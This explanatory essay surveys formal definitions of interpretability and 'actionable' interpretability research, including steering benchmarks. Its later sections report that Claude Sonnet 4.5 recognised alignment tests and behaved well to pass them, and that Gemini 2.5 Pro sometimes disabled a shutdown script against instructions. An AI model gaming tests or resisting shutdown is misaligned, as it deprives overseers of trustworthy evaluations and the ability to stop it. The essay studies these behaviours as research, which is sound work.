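Barbiero and colleagues propose using concepts to shorten the check. Suppose the lender's model reduces each applicant's bank records to five yes-or-no concepts, such as "missed a payment in the past two years", and decides from those alone. A loan officer could check all 2⁵ = 32 combinations in an afternoon, and each check would cover every applicant with that combination. But the number of combinations doubles with each added concept, so 30 concepts would require about a billion checks.

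Their theorem on bounded verification makes this precise. It assumes that there are fewer concepts than original features, that the concepts keep all the input's information about the output, and that the translation is sound, meaning that a translated word applies to the same objects as the original. For example, "red" can be soundly translated into the Latin "rubrum" but not into "unum" (one). Under these assumptions, K yes-or-no concepts need at most 2ᴷ checks.

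Much of the difficulty now lies in the assumption about translation. The 32 checks show whether the officer and the model draw the same conclusion from the same concepts, but not whether the model assigns those concepts correctly. A model's "snow" concept would have to match the user's idea of snow in every possible image, which is as hard to check as before. In practice, researchers train concepts to match human labels, but this shows agreement only on the labelled examples. The husky classifier described earlier reacted to light backgrounds as well as to snow, so a "snow" label would have been wrong for some pictures.

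The theorem also presents its assumptions as necessary for a shorter check, but the proof treats the model as a table and counts the rows. Someone who knows the model's form may need to check far fewer rows. For example, if the model and the user both add up 100 weighted yes-or-no features, they agree on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs if their scores match on 101 of them: the input with every feature off and the 100 inputs with only one feature on.

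A model can even pass with its concepts labelled the wrong way round. In another of their examples, a model with Latin labels marks a picture of a zero as "unum" (one) instead of "nulla" (zero). The translation turns "unum" into "zero" and "nulla" into "one", so the two mistakes cancel out and the user still gets the right answer. Anyone who read the Latin labels directly would be misled. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a step that compares the model's concepts with the user's and relabels them where necessary.

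### From one condition to a general recipe

In the 2026 follow-up, Barbiero and colleagues concluded that being able to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. They added three conditions. The model should keep only the information its task requires, its concepts should mean what the user's words mean, and it should have a form the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

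*The Standard Interpretable Model*, published in June 2026 by an overlapping team, turns this approach into a recipe for building models. The first step is to state what makes a model interpretable to a given user. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, the paper proposes three premises:

1. The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
2. The output depends only on those shared concepts.
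3. The model combines the concepts in a way the user can follow.

Each premise becomes a formula that measures how far a model violates it. Developers can penalise violations during training or design the model to make them impossible. Changing the premises leads to a different theory of interpretability, much as changing Euclid's postulates leads to a different geometry.

The formula for the second premise compares how the output and the concepts respond to small changes in the input. Suppose income is the only shared concept, and a lender's score has a slope of 3 for income and 4 for distance from the city centre. The violation is 4² / (3² + 4²) = 0.64. A violation of 0 would mean that only income affects the score. The result depends on the units. If we measure distance in miles instead of kilometres, the second slope becomes about 6.4 and the violation rises to 0.82, although the model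 has not changed.

The researchers applied this measure to the step-by-step working that the language model Qwen2.5 wrote alongside its answers, and found violations above 0.8. They concluded that the answers depended little on the information in the working. Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, did better. About 500 of its roughly 33,000 concepts were enough to bring the violation below 0.1. But 500 concepts are still too many for a person to follow, and limiting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

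The paper claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". To test this, the researchers trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A model that used only the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Adding a second component, which could use everything else in the text, closed most of the gap.

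This result is weaker than the claim. When the researchers switched off the second component of their design, the remaining model predicted about as badly as the one that used only concepts. The improvement came from information outside the shared concepts, which the second premise is meant to exclude. The experiment does show that developers can train a readable component alongside an opaque one without the opaque one interfering with it.

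### Agreeing with an unfair model

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone in group B and approves everyone else whose debt ratio is 40% or less. Of 100 applicants, 30 are in group B and meet that debt limit. One loan officer follows the same rules as the model, while another applies the debt limit but ignores group membership. The table shows how many of the model's decisions match each officer's.

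| | Prejudiced officer | Officer who ignores group |
|---|---|---|
| Model that refuses group B | 100 | 70 |
| Model that ignores group | 70 | 100 |

The discriminatory model is completely interpretable to the prejudiced officer, and removing the discrimination would make it less so. A model can therefore meet the definition without being fair, so the lender would still need a formal fairness criterion.

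In the table, h is the officer's own judgment, as in the digits example, where the user decides from their own knowledge whether a number is even. But h can also be what someone has learned to expect from the model. Barbiero and colleagues allow for this when they describe scientists forming hypotheses about how an unknown function behaves. On this reading, the second officer can also match the discriminatory model on all 100 applicants, after noticing that it refuses everyone in group B. This puts the officer in a good position to object, but it doesn't make the model fairer.

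The equation includes the model, the user and the translation, but not the true outcomes, so agreement can't establish causality or robustness either. A doctor who has read the asthma graph can predict the pneumonia model's ratings, but this doesn't make the ratings safe to act on. Students who know that the husky classifier relies on snow can predict its answers even on the photographs it gets wrong.

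Barbiero and colleagues could reply that a definition should cover only what interpretability is, and that experiments should test what it is good for. This seems right to a point. If "interpretable" meant "has the qualities that make a model fair", nobody could investigate whether interpretability helps with fairness. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) similarly separate a model's interpretability from whether it fits the world. By their definition, interpretability concerns a model's form, so Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong gravitational constant.

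Even with this reply, the lender still needs to run an experiment. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model*, researchers can check without a user study whether a model satisfies a given set of premises, but the choice of premises depends on the user and does require such studies. The paper's main example of a form that users can follow is a linear function. But in the apartment experiment, seeing all eight weights of a linear model made people worse at guessing its predictions. A model could formally satisfy the third premise and still be too hard for its users to follow.

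### Whether a universal definition is possible

Some researchers doubt that any formal definition could cover every case. Murphy (2023) goes furthest, writing in *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, a textbook that Doshi-Velez and Kim helped to write, that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) gives two reasons for caution. Interpretability depends on the domain, so a restrictive definition will not fit everywhere, and it depends on a person's understanding, which is subjective and hard to measure. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability in words for use in physics, but leave open whether their definition is good.

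Barbiero and colleagues answer that a definition can be mathematical and still take account of the user, because the user is a term in the equation. They also argue that the lack of a formal definition has left the field with long lists of desirable properties and no agreed way to relate them. However, the 2025 paper describes its definition as "not universal", and *The Standard Interpretable Model* allows different premises for different users.

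The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. Murphy is right if a universal definition has to give everyone the same verdict on a model, but Barbiero and colleagues have a candidate if it only has to provide one equation, filled in differently for each user. The equation is most useful for showing what a claim of interpretability leaves out. For example, a lender that calls its model interpretable would have to say to whom, under what translation and for which applicants.

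Even the general form may be incomplete. In the 2026 follow-up, Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that some properties people associate with interpretability, such as simplicity, have no agreed formal meaning, so nobody can yet show that their conditions cover those properties. They say researchers can add conditions as new properties come up. *The Standard Interpretable Model* also lists whether its premises are exhaustive as an open problem.

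## Judging interpretability by the actions it makes possible

Barbiero and colleagues responded to the lack of a definition by proposing one. Krishnan (2020) had instead argued, in *Against Interpretability*, that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a formal definition captures the right idea. This objection applies even if the mathematics is flawless, because there is no agreed notion of interpretability to check the definition against.

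Krishnan also argued that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. Speaking of a "black box problem" mistakes one possible solution for the problem, which discourages people from looking for other solutions. The lender, for example, can look for discrimination in its outcome table and reduce it by changing its threshold, without anyone having to understand the network. Krishnan therefore recommended discussing these goals directly wherever possible.

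Leblanc takes a milder view in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*. An interpretable model gives people an argument for or against trusting it, but this is "clarity, not a guarantee". Someone may know exactly how a model uses postcode and income without knowing whether the two together reveal ethnicity, so researchers mostly have to demonstrate fairness with statistics. Leblanc recommends applying explanation methods to interpretable models, partly to obtain measures of fairness. But the lender's outcome table needed only decisions, groups and repayments, so measuring fairness is closer to Krishnan's direct approach than to explanation.

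The main reply to Krishnan is that goals are incompletely specified, and a direct test covers only the goals that someone has specified. Reading a rule about asthma led the pneumonia researchers to suspect that intensive care had distorted the death rates. Once they suspected this, they could have investigated it without a readable model.

Lee and colleagues similarly argue that interpretation can help when the standard for judging a model is unknown or poorly defined. One of their examples shows that experiments can also uncover such problems. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Researchers found that models trained on popular datasets could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, so the models must have been using a shortcut. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretation will one day reveal such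 shortcuts without anyone having to think of the right experiment. To do that, a method would have to find the same mechanism each time, and sparse autoencoders, for example, often don't.

Valerie Chen, Jeffrey Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, built on Krishnan's argument by comparing explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither shows a patient's overall health. An explanation method should likewise answer one well-defined question, such as whether an image classifier relies on one object to detect another. It is only a potential diagnostic until researchers have tested it on that question.

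### Decisions as the standard

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard of this kind for the whole field. Under this standard, interpretability work is actionable if its insights about a model "inform or guide" actions with a purpose outside interpretability research. An action here is a decision that someone would not have made without the insight.

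Interpretability work can be more or less actionable in two respects, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to an exact procedure. Validation is how well someone has tested whether the action helps. A paper that only reported that the husky classifier relies on snow would score low on both. Recommending that photographs of huskies in snow be added to the training data would make it more concrete. To validate the recommendation, the researchers would have to retrain the classifier and test it on new photographs.

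Orgad and colleagues distinguish three kinds of action and propose different criteria for each.

| Kind of action | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what a model does | Removing harmful training examples | It beats ordinary methods, acts on real causes of the behaviour, works in other settings and leaves unrelated abilities intact |
| Deciding how to use a model | Overriding a doubtful diagnosis | People do the task better, understand the explanation and get consistent explanations |
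| Shaping future systems and rules | Auditing a model for dangerous mechanisms | Oversight becomes feasible or cheaper, and non-experts can follow the results |

In one of their examples of the first kind, robotics researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected a robot's performance, discarded the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. The used-car and apartment experiments tested the second kind. For the third, Orgad and colleagues say that nobody can yet credibly verify the absence of dangerous mechanisms, even in models whose weights are public.

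Some researchers blame the shortage of actionable work partly on incentives, since a paper can be accepted for a new method that has no demonstrated use. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers often compare their interpretability methods only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". A method can win such a comparison and still work less well than simply prompting the model. They therefore want methods to be compared with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) too, and cite a benchmark that does this.

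Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two versions of the language model Gemma 2 work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Besides prompting and fine-tuning, they tested steering, which edits the model's activations as it writes. The simplest way to find a direction for steering is to subtract one average from another:

w = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

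Adding a multiple of the direction w to the activations pushes the model towards the concept, and subtracting it pushes the model away. A sparse autoencoder already provides such a direction for each of its features.

A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

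Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, measured by AUC as in the pneumonia study. These are averages for up to 500 concepts:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
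| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Any answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of the answers steered with a sparse autoencoder were minimally acceptable on all three criteria. For prompting, the share must have been at least 45%.

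Interpretability methods did better at detection, where using the difference in averages slightly beat prompting. But counting words came close to both, so the texts must have contained many telltale words. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering, so a feature can reliably indicate that a concept is present without being a good way to produce it.

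The ranking also makes the line between interpretability and ordinary methods look clearer than it is. LoReFT, which came second, trains small edits to a model's activations. Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning, but Orgad and colleagues count the general approach among interpretability's successes, because interpretability findings inspired it.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to bad labels. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from machine-written descriptions of the features, which often described single words and missed broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched features to the tags that people had given their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches from each search. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark,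 though still below prompting.

This shows that some features are much better for steering than the first results implied. It doesn't show that autoencoders have caught up with fine-tuning, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts, which were harder to understand. Prompting improved with the simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Picking the best matches also tests autoencoders on the concepts they represent well, whereas a developer usually has a particular concept in mind.

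Orgad and colleagues also cite *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark that includes a test of how well methods locate a given causal variable inside a model. A supervised method did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. The test is useful, but it compares ways of analysing a network and leaves out prompting and fine-tuning.

### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

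Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage in such benchmarks because developers train models to follow instructions. The advantage may disappear if a model has reason to doubt the prompt. For example, a model that suspects it is being tested may not believe a prompt that describes the situation as real use.

Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe such a problem in Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Orgad and colleagues rate the audit highly for both concreteness and validation. Their six-step checklist applies to it as follows:

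1. **Define a goal.** The auditors wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test.
2. **Identify the audience.** The result was for the people assessing the model before its release.
3. **Propose a concrete action.** The interpretability team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, so that the auditors could repeat the tests.
4. **Validate it.** The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.
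5. **Use a realistic setting.** The team studied a leading model that was about to go into use, although Nanda and colleagues consider today's alignment tests highly contrived.
6. **Apply practical measures of success.** A direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The ordinary alternative would be more realistic tests, but these are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model.

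The finding changed how the auditors read the test result, because they could no longer treat 0% as evidence that the model was aligned. Nanda and colleagues do not report that the finding changed the model's training or release.

The last step of the checklist also includes checking for side effects of the intervention, and the evidence on these is less complete. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but think it is important to check. They also mention that several other directions stopped the model from talking about tests without leading it to attempt blackmail. Those directions may have removed only the remarks and left the suspicion in place, or the chosen direction may have done more than remove suspicion. Researchers could investigate this by subtracting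 the chosen direction in situations that the model already takes to be real, where removing suspicion should change very little.

Nanda and colleagues do not count the audit as interpretability, because the auditors used the model's internals to control it while only partly understanding what was happening. Orgad and colleagues include it because the auditors analysed the model's internal activations. For Krishnan, this disagreement would hardly matter, since the auditors wanted a trustworthy test result and found a way to get closer to one.

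### Specific problems and open-ended curiosity

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks compute. They now recommend choosing an important problem and measuring progress with a proxy task, a test on current models that stands in for the real goal. They came to this view partly through their work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to make autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy any purpose required. They learned more from specific tasks, such as testing their prediction that classifiers built from autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data. After that prediction turned out to be mostly false, they reduced their work on the technique, though they still find it useful for discovering things in a model that nobody was looking for.

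They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems when it learned that asking for the next one would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's step-by-step reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. People often misread such reasoning, as Levy and colleagues found, so the researchers tested their conclusion by changing the prompt. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the researchers stopped there without examining its activations. In later work by another group, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the same instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

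Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda and colleagues with a story about glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which had enormous practical value. Nine years later, Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and used it to show the Venetian senate distant ships. The telescope had obvious military uses, but Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it is a second example of intelligence, which researchers can take apart to study what thinking is.

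Orgad and colleagues summarise Bau as arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Bau makes a stronger claim, that these questions deserve study even if the answers never have a practical use. A standard based on actions cannot measure that kind of value. He also thinks the most important interpretability research helps people learn from AI, and that researchers do too little of it. One such study extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

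Galileo's success is weaker evidence for undirected research than it may seem. A reader pointed out that Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the post. We also remember people whose curiosity led to discoveries much better than we remember those who found nothing.

AI research provides more direct evidence. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. Their discovery led to better designs for another type of model. Orgad and colleagues trace a method for editing facts in language models to an earlier paper on how the models store information. That paper recommended no specific action. Both discoveries would have looked unpromising if judged only by their immediate use.

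The two sides hold similar views on what researchers should do. Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to follow their curiosity but think too many already do. They suggest exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests whether the findings are real. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Two weeks would be far too short for work like theirs, but Nanda and colleagues allow longer periods and mainly want people to make a conscious decision to continue.

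The audit supports both views. It solved a specific problem, but it began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. According to Nanda and colleagues, the Anthropic team finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not especially helpful before then. The team also has early access to new models, where unexplored behaviour is easier to find, so its methods may work less well for others.

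### Whether "actionable" is one measure

Research on explanations already uses "actionable" in another sense, for explanations that show people affected by a decision what they could change to get a different one. For example, an explanation might show a rejected loan applicant that they could qualify by earning more. An explanation that is useless to the applicant can still be actionable under Orgad and colleagues' definition if it leads the lender to fix the model.

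The same information can therefore be useful to one audience and not to another. Researchers used the apartment-price model's weights to find a case where it would go wrong, but seeing the weights made participants worse at correcting that mistake. Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name their audience, and they don't combine their own criteria into a single score.

Even with one audience, someone has to choose which outcome to judge an action by. Suppose an analysis leads the lender to drop a feature, and dropping it improves accuracy but lowers the approval rate among people in group B who would repay. The action succeeds when judged by accuracy but fails when judged by equal opportunity. Researchers also disagree about which outcomes matter. Orgad and colleagues count both safety and better performance, but they cite others who regard safety as the only proper goal and worry that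 performance gains will make AI more dangerous.

The definition also doesn't specify whose objectives count. If polished explanations persuade rejected loan applicants not to appeal, the lender has fewer complaints to handle and so meets an objective outside interpretability. Orgad and colleagues say that actions should ideally bring improvements such as better-calibrated trust, but their definition doesn't require this.

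Measuring outcomes also brings back the problem of incompleteness, because a test can omit part of what researchers care about. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do perfectly on a test by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how a task might differ from the real goal.

Finally, a standard based on changed decisions can undervalue reassuring results. Suppose the misalignment rate had stayed at 0% after the Anthropic team suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The auditors would have had better evidence that the model was safe, but they might have made the same decisions. Under a strict reading of the definition, the work would then have led to no action. It would be fairer to ask whether any possible result of the audit would have changed a decision, which people can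 judge before they know the result.
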